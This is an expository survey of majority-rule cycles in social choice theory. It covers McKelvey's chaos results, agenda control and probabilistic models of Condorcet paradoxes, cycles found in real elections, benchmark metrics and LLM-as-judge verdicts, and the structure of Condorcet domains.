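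The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, if people prefer policies closer to their own ideal and no policy is unbeaten, a chain of majority wins leads from any policy to any other. With two or more dimensions, an unbeaten policy almost never exists. Norman Schofield published related results for other smooth preferences in 1978. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the 1976 result to much more general preferences and showed that the chains can lead even to policies that everyone likes less than some alternative.

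Adding all the comparisons that chains of majorities imply is unlikely to produce a partial order, because almost every policy would end up both above and below every other. McKelvey concluded that the method is probably useless for choosing among such policies.

A supermajority requirement can stop these chains. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, studied policies that form a bounded region without holes or dents, and people with convex preferences, meaning roughly that they like compromises between policies they like. With m dimensions, some policy is unbeatable if a change needs the support of more than m/(m + 1) of the people. In two dimensions this is more than two-thirds, so none of the three changes in the table would pass. As the number of dimensions grows, the requirement approaches unanimity.

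Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which requiring a 64% majority prevents cycles, regardless of the number of dimensions. In the simplest case, people prefer policies closer to their ideal points, and the ideal points of a large population form a single cluster whose density has a concave logarithm. A bell curve meets this condition, as do points spread evenly over a convex region. No policy can then win 64% of the vote against the average of all the ideal points.

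The proof uses the fact that, in such distributions, any straight cut through the average leaves at least 1/e of the population, or about 37%, on each side. When people choose between the average and a rival policy, a straight cut halfway between the two separates their supporters. The average lies on its own supporters' side, so the rival can attract at most about 63%.

The theorem assumes a single cluster of ideal points, and its conclusion can fail without one. In the triangle, the ideal points are in three separate places, and y beats the average, z, with 67% support. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that one policy is unbeatable, which does not by itself rule out cycles among the others.

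### The power to set the agenda

These chains give power to whoever decides what the group votes on. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* with the rankings from the three-voter example. The current policy is z, and a chair who does not vote prefers w, then x, then y, then z. If the voters consider only the current vote, the chair can propose y, x and w in turn. Each proposal passes by 2 to 1, and the group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z to w.

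People who look ahead can prevent this if the chair must announce all the proposals in advance. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that the chair then cannot obtain any policy that the current one *covers*. One policy covers another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. Here z covers w, because z beats both w and x, and x is the only policy that w beats. To make people give up z for w, the chair would need to threaten them with a policy that beats z but loses to w, but only y beats z, and y also beats w.

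The chair does best by proposing x and then y. If x passes, it will beat y in the second vote, and if x fails, y will beat z. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y, and x wins by 2 to 1.

But a chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result can still get w. In the final vote, the chair proposes their favourite among the policies that would beat the current one. Everyone can predict this and work backwards:

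| Current policy | Result with one vote left | Result with two votes left | Result with three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three votes left, the chair proposes y. If it passes, the group will end up with w. If it fails, z remains with two votes left, and the group will end up with x. The second and third voters prefer w to x, so they vote for y, even though it is the third voter's least favourite policy. They all know they cannot keep z, because a majority would replace it with y in the final vote.

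Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of voting, the chair always gets their favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, the chair and a majority both prefer some alternative to it. If the majority relation is transitive, this condition holds only when the chair's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The condition almost always holds for policies with three or more dimensions, and it holds when a group is dividing a sum of money. A chair can therefore gain by combining a simple proposal with payments or unrelated issues. The result depends on a deadline, because the chair has much less power if the group can always reopen the question.

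*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that moving policy a long way from the centre can take many votes. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side of it, and the *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk has radius r, each vote can move policy at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. A single vote can return policy to that centre from any point more than 2r away.

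In the triangle, the yolk has a radius of one and reaches halfway to the ideal points, which gives the chair a lot of room to steer the outcome. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be much smaller, relative to the spread of opinion, in larger groups. A chair who wanted an extreme policy would then need a long series of proposals that swung from side to side, and people would have to vote for each one even if it was barely better for them than the last.

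Procedural rules can restrict the chair further. In many English-speaking legislatures, the last vote includes the status quo, so a new policy must beat it directly. Under this rule, the chair in the three-voter example could replace z only with y.

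## How often cycles occur

The limits on chains and cycles don't determine how often the possible ones occur. Theorists have calculated the chance of a cycle from assumptions about how people form their rankings. Other researchers have counted cycles in real votes and usually found far fewer than those calculations would imply.

### When every ranking is equally likely

Most calculations start from a model in which each person independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Social choice theorists call this model *impartial culture*. With three options and a large, odd number of people, all the probabilities follow from the chance that a given option beats both of the others.

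Consider option A. Of the six possible rankings, four place A first or last, and people with those rankings vote the same way in both of A's comparisons. The other two rankings place A in the middle, and people who hold them vote for A in one comparison and against it in the other. A's two margins therefore tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. In a large group the two margins follow a bell curve in two dimensions, and the chance that both are positive is:

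1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 30.4%

Each option has this 30.4% chance of beating both others, and at most one can do so, so a Condorcet winner exists 3 × 30.4% ≈ 91.2% of the time. In the other 8.8% of cases, every option loses once, and the three form a cycle. In *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018) count this among the earliest results in social choice theory and credit it partly to Guilbaud's 1952 paper.

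When A beats B and B beats C, C beats A about 22% of the time (4.4/19.6), which completes a cycle. B beats C in half of all cases and beats both A and C in 30.4%, so A beats B and B beats C in the remaining 19.6%. The cycle A → B → C → A has a probability of 4.4%, half of the 8.8% for cycles in either direction.

If the group instead tossed a coin for each pair, the chain would close 50% of the time, and two of the eight possible sets of results (25%) would be cycles. Closure is less than half as likely under impartial culture because everyone who accepts both links of the chain rejects the closing link.

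Cycles are less common in small groups. With three options, three people produce a cycle only if each holds a different ranking from the same ranking wheel, which happens in 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6%.

The number of options matters much more. According to figures that Hazła and colleagues quote from a 1968 calculation, a large group has a Condorcet winner 51.1% of the time with ten options and 25.5% of the time with 27. For a very large number of options m, the chance is approximately √(8π ln m)/m, which tends to zero as m grows. This approximation is rough at 27 options, where it gives 34%.

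Many groups with a Condorcet winner also have cycles among the other options. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, and each set has an 8.8% chance of forming a cycle, so a group ranking ten options has between ten and eleven such cycles on average. About half of these groups still have a Condorcet winner.

As the number of options grows, it becomes almost certain that a cycle runs through all of them. C. E. Bell proved this for impartial culture in 1981. In *Choosing from a Large Tournament*, Fey proves a stronger result for a model in which a coin toss decides each pair: with many options, almost certainly no option covers another. Fey conjectures that the same is true of impartial culture. If no option covers another, Shepsle and Weingast's limit on a chair who announces all proposals in advance would exclude no options. Some options still win more comparisons than others, but the leader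 is barely ahead of the runner-up.

These results about options assume a large group, but a small group can also face many options, as when a few friends choose among hundreds of holiday rentals. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, was the first to work out how fast the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks as options are added for groups of more than three people. For 2k − 1 people and a large number of options m, the chance is approximately m^(−(k−1)/k) times a constant that depends only on the number of people. For three people, the chance is about 2.78/√m, or 28% with 100 rentals and 2.8% with 10,000. For five people it falls faster, in proportion to m^(−2/3).

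### Departures from the model

A Condorcet winner can be less likely than it is under impartial culture, which some theorists regarded as the worst case because they thought any real pattern in people's preferences would make a Condorcet winner more likely. Sauermann's counterexample uses the rotated rankings that produce the strongest possible cycles and lets each person start at a random place in the rotation. Three people then have a Condorcet winner only if at least two of them start at the same place, which has a probability of (3m − 2)/m² for m options. With 100 options this is 3%, compared with 28% under impartial culture. Sauermann proves that no other way of drawing rankings at random gives a lower chance.

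In a large group, even a slight departure from equal chances can determine whether a cycle occurs. List (2001) shows this for three options in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, using a condition he credits to Nicholas Miller. The condition concerns the people who remain after each ranking is cancelled against its reverse, such as A, B, C against C, B, A. The majority relation is a cycle exactly when these people hold all three rankings of one wheel and fewer than half of them hold any one ranking. In the 19-voter example, nothing cancels and the largest group has eight members, fewer than half.

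As a group grows, the share of people with each ranking approaches that ranking's probability. The chance of a cycle therefore tends to one if the probabilities meet the condition for a cycle, and to zero if they clearly fail it. Impartial culture lies exactly on the boundary because it makes every ranking equally likely, so opposing preferences over each pair of options cancel.

Suppose the ranking A, B, C is one percentage point more likely than under impartial culture, and C, A, B is one point less likely. On average, 51% of people then prefer A to C, and 51% prefer B to C. Among 10,000 people, each of these majorities has an expected margin of 200, with a typical random variation of 100. Among a million people, the expected margin is 20,000 and the typical variation is only 1,000, so C almost certainly loses to both A and B, which rules out a cycle.

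List considers departures from impartial culture that prevent cycles more typical than those that produce them, because the condition for a cycle is more demanding. The geometry of the model supports this view, since only 8.8% of small departures lead to a cycle if they are equally likely in every direction, the same share as under impartial culture. People may also have a systematic reason to favour the same option. List and Robert Goodin argued that if one option is the best, and each person is slightly more likely to favour it than any other, then in a large group it almost certainly beats all its rivals.

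Near-ties, by contrast, make cycles more likely. Hazła and colleagues still assume impartial culture but consider only cases in which every margin is close to zero. All combinations of pairwise results are then about equally likely, because a bell curve is almost flat near its peak and the correlation between margins hardly matters there. With three options, the chance of a cycle rises from 8.8% to 25%. With ten, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls from 51% to 10/2⁹, or about 2%. The result applies only when the margins are small compared with the square root of the number of voters. For a million voters, every margin would have to be far below 1,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point.

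### Cycles in real elections

A group can lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle. If two options tie with each other and beat all the rest, neither is a Condorcet winner, but there may be no cycle. When no pair ties, the lack of a Condorcet winner does imply a cycle, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes for AI responses.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, describe a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority of them. But every election had at least one party that qualified as a winner if ties were allowed.

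Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, held between 1996 and 2021. An average of about 1,730 people per survey rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated parties last. To test whether chance could explain the results, they redrew each sample 10,000 times.

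A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. Weighting the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed the Peruvian cycle, and Alejandro Toledo then beat every rival in 96.7% of the redrawn samples. In 232 of the 253 elections, none of the 10,000 redrawn samples had a cycle at the top. Cycles further down were also rare. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) formed a cycle, compared with 8.8% under impartial culture.

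Their explanation is that ideology gives preferences a common structure. People tend to like parties close to their own position on a left–right scale, so they seldom rank the middle one of three parties last. This makes cycles unlikely even when margins are narrow. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle could have arisen if both results had reversed while D66 still beat GroenLinks. But only about 5% of respondents held the ranking that favours both reversals, which puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66, the middle party, last.

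The surveys have a blind spot, however. In a sample of 1,730 people, chance alone typically moves a margin by about 2.4% of the sample, so a survey cannot confirm a cycle that depends on a smaller margin. Complete sets of ballots do not have this problem. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined ballots from four sources:

| Source | Number of votes | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
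| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.63% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% |

The US figures include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Both of the US exceptions were genuine cycles among three candidates:

| Election | Results that form the cycle |
|---|---|
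| Minneapolis city council, Ward 2, 2021 | Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15, Arab beat Gordon by 225 |
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 |

About 10,000 people voted in the Minneapolis ward. If 15 ballots out of 10,000 decide whether a cycle exists, a survey of 1,730 people would almost certainly be too small to show whether there is one.

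At least one of the 14 Scottish exceptions is a cycle. In the ward of West Garioch in 2022, three candidates each beat the remaining five and lost to one of the other two. In two other wards, a standard method for choosing a winner produced a tie, which may mean that a pair of candidates had equal support.

Many of the online polls probably had no Condorcet winner because of ties, which are more common in small polls. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. If ten people are each equally likely to favour either of two options, the options tie 25% of the time, but with 300 people this falls to 5%. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least ten votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*. The 26% of polls in the table without a Condorcet winner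 is therefore an upper limit on the share with a cycle at the top.

The "voters" in an election need not be people. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) assembled rankings from sources such as Tour de France stages, weekly tennis rankings, music charts and indicators of the quality of life in cities. Each Tour de France stage, for example, is treated as a voter, with the riders ranked by their times. They drew 500 elections from each of twelve datasets, each election with 15 options and 30 voters.

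Of these elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. Another 8% had only a weak one, an option that ties with at least one rival and loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another. These elections must contain a cycle, because repeatedly moving from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier option.

The city rankings were the extreme case. Only 37% had a Condorcet winner and another 28% had only a weak one, so the remaining 35% must contain a cycle. A city that scores well on one indicator may do badly on another, and there is no shared ideology to make the indicators' rankings similar. The sampling probably contributed to the ties, since Boehmer and Schaar drew the 30 voters from 12 indicators, with repeats.

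The low rates of cycles in political elections do not apply to votes on policies. Voters in an election choose from a short list of candidates, whereas McKelvey's theorem concerns a choice among all the points in a policy space, where almost every point belongs to a cycle.

### Benchmark metrics as voters

Similar conflicts arise when developers compare AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, and many benchmarks measure speed and other qualities as well as accuracy. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each metric as a voter and each AI model as an option. Their main data come from MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and cover 23 language models. In formal logic, three of the metrics rank three of the models like this:

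| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

The rankings form a wheel, and the majority relation is GPT-4 → Qwen1.5 → GPT-3.5 → GPT-4.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. For each subject, they searched every combination of three of the six metrics and three models with complete data, and these combinations can number about 30,000. A single cycle was enough to count the subject, so this result does not mean that a typical comparison has a 51-in-57 chance of producing one.

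They also measured how often cycles arise without such a search, using 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. Across all subjects, 93.65% of the 198,702 resulting profiles had a transitive majority relation, compared with 66.64% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics. Some of the intransitive profiles may be due to ties instead of cycles, because many of the metric sets contain an even number of metrics (four or six).

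With three metrics and a fixed rule for breaking ties, every failure is a cycle. The rate then depends heavily on which metrics vote:

| Metrics | Profiles without a cycle |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two measures of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One measure of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The accuracy measures differ mainly in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so they produce nearly the same ranking. Two of them can form a majority against any third metric. A developer can therefore eliminate cycles by adding near-duplicates of one metric, but that metric then determines the result.

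Two collections of tests on older kinds of machine-learning programs show how much the trade-offs matter. In the first, Gordienko and colleagues compared six programs on accuracy and two forms of robustness. Cycles appeared in 12 of 63 datasets, but only three datasets had no Condorcet winner. In the second, they compared seven programs on accuracy, training time and running time. Cycles appeared in 40 of 80 datasets, and 19 datasets had no Condorcet winner.

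### Cycles from a single AI judge

Each metric has a consistent ranking, so these cycles come entirely from combining the metrics. A language model that compares responses two at a time can produce a cycle by itself. Developers often use such models as judges because they are cheaper than human raters.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, on responses from three AI models to the same instruction. Each pair of responses was presented in both orders and the verdicts were averaged, because judges tend to favour a response based on its position. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case, close to the 25% that coin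 tosses would give. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not distinguish the responses, so its verdicts reflected its biases.

Cycles among 20 AI models disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. Each instruction acts like a voter, and most of these voters are consistent. A few cycles appeared when the researchers dropped their precautions and asked for one verdict per pair in a random order.

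Repeated answers from one inconsistent judge may also resemble the votes of people who disagree. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a language model has several consistent orderings and that each answer comes from one of them, picked at random.

A cycle can arise from just two such orderings if one is firmer than the other. In the following invented example, 60% of a model's answers come from a mild preference for C over B over A, and 40% come from a strong preference for A over B over C:

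| Comparison | Mild ordering (60% of answers) | Strong ordering (40% of answers) | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 27% | 88% | 51% |
| B over C | 27% | 88% | 51% |
| C over A | 88% | 2% | 54% |

The minority ordering wins the first two comparisons because it is firmer than the mild ordering. It loses the third because both orderings are firm on that comparison and the mild one accounts for more of the answers.

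Chawla and colleagues tested the idea on seven models with publicly available parameters. The models compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and presented each pair in both orders.

They first checked whether one ordering plus random noise could explain the answers. If it could, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C would pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This requirement is stricter than having no cycles, because a model that picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, violates it without forming a cycle. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were larger than noise could explain, and they remained when the wording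 and order were fixed.

The number of orderings that best fitted the answers ranged from one to about five. To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held back some pairs and predicted the answers to them. In most cases, using several orderings predicted these answers at least as well as using one. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

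On factual questions, the extra orderings look more like persistent mistakes than differences in values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, although the city is 19th. The evidence for separate orderings is also indirect, because errors correlated across items could produce a similar pattern and nobody has yet matched the inferred orderings to anything inside the models.

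### Human feedback on AI responses

Chawla and colleagues applied the same analysis to people's answers about the runaway car and found three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favours children and pregnant women, and the second favours doctors and executives. These orderings clearly show disagreement but do not establish a cycle. If all three were equally firm and free of noise, the largest would win every comparison by itself, since it has more than half the weight.

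No one appears to have directly measured how often majority preferences over AI responses form cycles. This would require several people to compare all three pairs among the same three responses, for many prompts. With only one comparison per pair, researchers could not tell whether a cycle came from a divided group or one careless rater.

The existing cyclic datasets are artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) use datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Researchers selected responses for which A is better than B on one quality, B is better than C on another, and C is better than A on some quality. Because the standard of comparison changes along the cycle, the cycle can occur without a divided group or an inconsistent judge. The datasets in *Beyond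 Bradley-Terry Models* contain between 216 and 363 examples each, but these examples were selected to form cycles, so their number doesn't show how common cycles are.

The rate of cycles in real feedback probably depends on how the responses are chosen. Several responses from one model to the same prompt may be close in quality, and cycles are more common when votes are nearly tied or when an AI judge compares options of similar quality. Responses from models of very different ability should produce fewer cycles.

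## Sets of rankings that never produce a cycle

Cycles were rare in the election surveys, probably because voters see parties on a common left–right scale. Under a stricter assumption of the same kind, that everyone's ranking comes from a suitable set, majority voting cannot produce a cycle, no matter how many people hold each ranking.

### A shared left–right scale

Duncan Black described the best-known set of this kind, the *single-peaked* rankings, in 1948. Suppose four parties are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A ranking is single-peaked if parties get steadily worse as we move away from the voter's favourite in either direction. A voter whose favourite is 2 may rank the parties 2, 3, 4, 1 or 2, 1, 3, 4, but not 2, 4, 3, 1, because 3 lies between 2 and 4. Voters must agree on the order of the parties along the scale, but they need not agree on the distances between them.

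The last party in a single-peaked ranking is always at one end of the scale. Once we remove it, the next-to-last party is at one end of the remaining scale, and so on. This gives two choices for every place except the first, so with m parties there are 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings. With four parties, eight of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked.

Three voters might rank the parties 1, 2, 3, 4; 2, 3, 4, 1; and 3, 2, 1, 4. Their favourites are 1, 2 and 3, so the median favourite is 2. Party 2 beats any party to its right, because everyone whose favourite is 2 or further left prefers 2, and these voters are a majority. The same argument works for parties to its left, so with an odd number of voters the median favourite is always a Condorcet winner. Party 3 also beats 1 and 4, and 1 beats 4, so the majority relation is the ranking 2, 3, 1, 4. This ranking is single-peaked, although none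 of the three voters holds it.

No left–right scale fits the 19-voter example, because whichever option we put in the middle, one group ranks it last. Eight people rank A last, six rank B last and five rank C last. If the five people who rank the options A, B, C swapped B and C, nobody would rank C last, and the scale B, C, A would fit everyone. The cycle would also disappear, since C would beat A by 14 to 5 and B by 11 to 8, and A would beat B by 11 to 8.

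### Value restriction

On a shared scale, the middle option of any three is never ranked worst of them. In the 1960s, Benjamin Ward, Amartya Sen and Ken-ichi Inada developed a more general condition, usually known by Sen's name for it, *value restriction* (Puppe and Slinko 2025, *Condorcet Domains*). A set of rankings satisfies it if, among any three options, at least one is never ranked best, never ranked middle or never ranked worst of the three. Different triples may satisfy it in different ways.

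With an odd number of voters, each version prevents a cycle among the three options:

- If one option is never best, everyone's best is one of the other two. More than half of the voters share the same best option, which beats both others.
- If one option is never worst, more than half of the voters share the same worst option, which loses to both others.
- If one option is never in the middle, it is either best or worst for everyone, so it beats both others or loses to both.

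In a cycle of three, every option wins once and loses once, so none of these results can occur in one. Checking triples is enough when no pair ties, because every longer cycle then includes three options that form a cycle among themselves.

The condition is also necessary. The six rankings of three options form two wheels, one consisting of A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and the other of their reverses. If a set contains a complete wheel, one voter for each ranking in that wheel produces a cycle. If the set lacks at least one ranking from each wheel, a missing ranking from one wheel and a missing ranking from the other put exactly one option in the same place. No other ranking puts that option there, so it never takes that place in the set. For example, if A, B, C and A, C, B are missing, no ranking in the set has A as the best option.

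A *Condorcet domain* is a set of rankings from which no profile can produce a majority cycle. These are exactly the sets that satisfy value restriction. An even number of voters may produce ties but not a cycle, because every margin in a cycle would be at least two and the cycle would survive the addition of one more voter. The majority relation is then a partial order, as Puppe and Slinko note in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*. The majority relation in the first section's four-person example was not transitive, which was possible only because the four people's rankings include a complete wheel.

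A set of rankings that violates value restriction could produce a cycle, but a particular profile drawn from that set may not have one. In an earlier example, the cycle disappeared when two of the 19 people switched to B, C, A, even though all three rankings of the wheel were still present.

On a Condorcet domain, majority voting with an odd number of people meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. One option also beats every other, so if people vote sincerely and the chair includes that option, the chair can't change the winner by reordering a series of pairwise votes.

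### The hexagon of rankings

The six rankings of three options form a hexagon in which each step swaps two neighbouring options. We start from the reference ranking A, B, C. Swapping A and B first gives B, A, C, and further swaps give B, C, A and then C, B, A. Swapping B and C first gives A, C, B, and further swaps give C, A, B and then C, B, A again.

We can describe each ranking by the pairs it reverses relative to the reference ranking. One ranking is below another if the second reverses every pair the first does. Under this order, called the weak Bruhat order, the rankings form a lattice with A, B, C at the bottom and C, B, A at the top. The elements of this lattice are all full rankings, unlike those of the lattice of preorders.

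The table goes round the hexagon. The last four columns show the largest safe sets that contain both the reference ranking and its reverse:

| Ranking | Pairs reversed | Wheel | B never worst | B never best | A never middle | C never middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B, A, C | AB | second | yes | | | yes |
| B, C, A | AB, AC | first | yes | | yes | |
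| C, B, A | AB, AC, BC | second | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | AC, BC | first | | yes | | yes |
| A, C, B | BC | second | | yes | yes | |

Each wheel consists of every other corner. A set is safe if it leaves out at least one corner from each wheel. The largest safe sets leave out exactly one from each, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 of them, each with four rankings. In six of these sets, the missing corners are neighbours, and one option is either never best or never worst. In the other three, the missing corners are opposite each other, and one option is never in the middle.

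### Majority rule as a lattice formula

Safe sets have a simpler structure than the whole hexagon. Danilov and Koshevoy (2013), in *Maximal Condorcet Domains*, prove that a Condorcet domain is a distributive sublattice of the lattice of all rankings if it is maximal and contains both the reference ranking and its exact reverse. A domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible. The paper's abstract mentions only maximality, but the proof also depends on the domain containing those two rankings.

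A sublattice contains the join and meet of any two of its members. A lattice is *distributive* if its operations satisfy the rule

x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z)

where ∨ is the join and ∧ is the meet. The full hexagon breaks this rule. The join of B, A, C and A, C, B has to reverse AB and BC. B is then above A and C above B, so transitivity puts C above A as well, and the join is C, B, A. Its meet with B, C, A is B, C, A. But if we first take the meet of B, C, A with each of the two rankings, we get B, A, C and A, B, C, whose join is only B, A, C.

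The problem comes from the extra reversal that transitivity forced. A safe set that contains C, B, A cannot also contain both B, A, C and A, C, B, because the three form a wheel. Likewise, a safe set that contains A, B, C cannot contain both B, C, A and C, A, B. In the remaining cases, the join reverses exactly the pairs that at least one of the two rankings reverses, and the meet reverses exactly the pairs that both reverse. Joins and meets then correspond to unions and intersections of sets of reversed pairs, so they satisfy the distributive rule.

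Because any ranking can serve as the reference, the second condition requires only that a domain contain some pair of exactly opposite rankings. All nine of the largest safe sets for three options contain such a pair. For four options, however, Danilov and Koshevoy give a set of four rankings, 1234, 2314, 2413 and 2143, to which no opposite pair can be added without making a cycle possible. The theorem therefore does not cover any maximal domain that contains these four.

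Danilov and Koshevoy also express majority rule as a lattice formula. With an odd number of voters, we take every group that contains more than half of them, find the meet of its members' rankings, and then take the join of all these meets. For the three voters and four parties, with 1, 2, 3, 4 as the reference, the reversed pairs are:

| Ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
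| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 12, 13, 14 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 12, 13, 23 |

The second and third voters both reverse the pairs 12 and 13, so their meet is 2, 3, 1, 4. Every other majority includes the first voter, who reverses no pairs, so its meet is the reference ranking. The join of these meets is 2, 3, 1, 4, as before.

The formula always gives the ordinary majority relation, because it reverses a pair if all the members of some majority do, that is, if more than half of the voters do. It is useful because it shows why the result stays in the domain. A sublattice contains the meets and joins of its members, so it contains any ranking we build from them this way.

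### The majority outcome as a median

Puppe and Slinko reach the same result without a reference ranking. They treat a domain as a network in which each ranking is a point. One ranking is *between* two others if it agrees with them on every pair they agree on. Two rankings are linked if no other ranking in the domain is between them.

For the eight single-peaked rankings of four parties, the network is a line with a square in the middle. It runs from 1234 through 2134 to 2314, then splits into two branches, one through 3214 and the other through 2341, that meet at 3241. The line then continues through 3421 to 4321.

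This is a *median graph*, meaning that for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. For the voters at 1234, 2341 and 3214, that point is 2314, the majority ranking. For any odd number of voters, the majority ranking is the point with the smallest total distance, counted in links, to the voters. For these three voters, the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Black's median voter is a median on the scale of parties, whereas the median here is taken among whole rankings. The two ideas are most alike when the network is a single line. Such a domain is *single-crossing*, meaning that its rankings can be ordered so that each pair of options switches places at most once along the sequence. The majority ranking is then that of the voter in the middle of the sequence. Apart from single-crossing domains, the only domains in which some voter always holds the majority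 ranking are certain sets of four rankings whose network is a square, such as the four rankings of A, B and C in which A is never in the middle.

The median account covers more domains than the lattice theorem. A domain has a median graph whenever it is *closed*, meaning that it contains the majority ranking of any odd number of voters who choose their rankings from it. Any Condorcet domain can be made closed by adding the missing majority rankings. A closed domain that also contains two opposite rankings is a distributive lattice, even if it is not maximal. A closed domain without such a pair may not be a lattice.

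### The size and variety of safe sets

A larger domain gives people more freedom to disagree. In 1978, R. C. Johnson conjectured that a Condorcet domain on m options has at most 2^(m−1) rankings, the size of the largest single-peaked domain. Two years later, Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush found a counterexample with nine rankings of four options, where the conjectured limit is eight. John Craven, unaware of the earlier work, made the same conjecture in 1992.

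Peter Fishburn then found a general way to build larger domains. He numbered the options and imposed a condition on the middle option of every triple: it is never best if its number is even and never worst if its number is odd. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, give the exact maximum for up to eight options:

| Options | All rankings | Single-peaked | Largest Condorcet domain | Share of all rankings |
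|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 6% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 2% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 | 0.6% |

Fishburn's method produces the largest possible set of rankings for up to seven options, but for eight it gives only 222, while the largest known set has 224. According to *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (Puppe and Slinko, 2024), that larger set contains no two rankings that are exact reverses of each other, so the lattice theorem does not apply to it.

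Karpov and colleagues set new size records for domains with nine to 25 options. Up to 20 options, they overlapped two copies of a large domain and used a computer to search for conditions on the triples that neither copy covered. Their domain for 20 options has 3,155,366 rankings, compared with 524,288 single-peaked ones. But 20 options can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so even this domain contains fewer than one in 700 billion of the possible rankings. The share tends to zero as options are added, because the size of a domain grows at most exponentially, as Ran Raz proved in 2000, while the number of rankings grows factorially.

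Maximal domains are also very diverse. There are 18 for four options and 688 for five, if we count two as the same when relabelling the options or reversing every ranking turns one into the other. For six options there are 256,895, though this figure counts a domain and its reversal separately. Danilov and Koshevoy construct a maximal domain with only four rankings for any number of options from three upwards.

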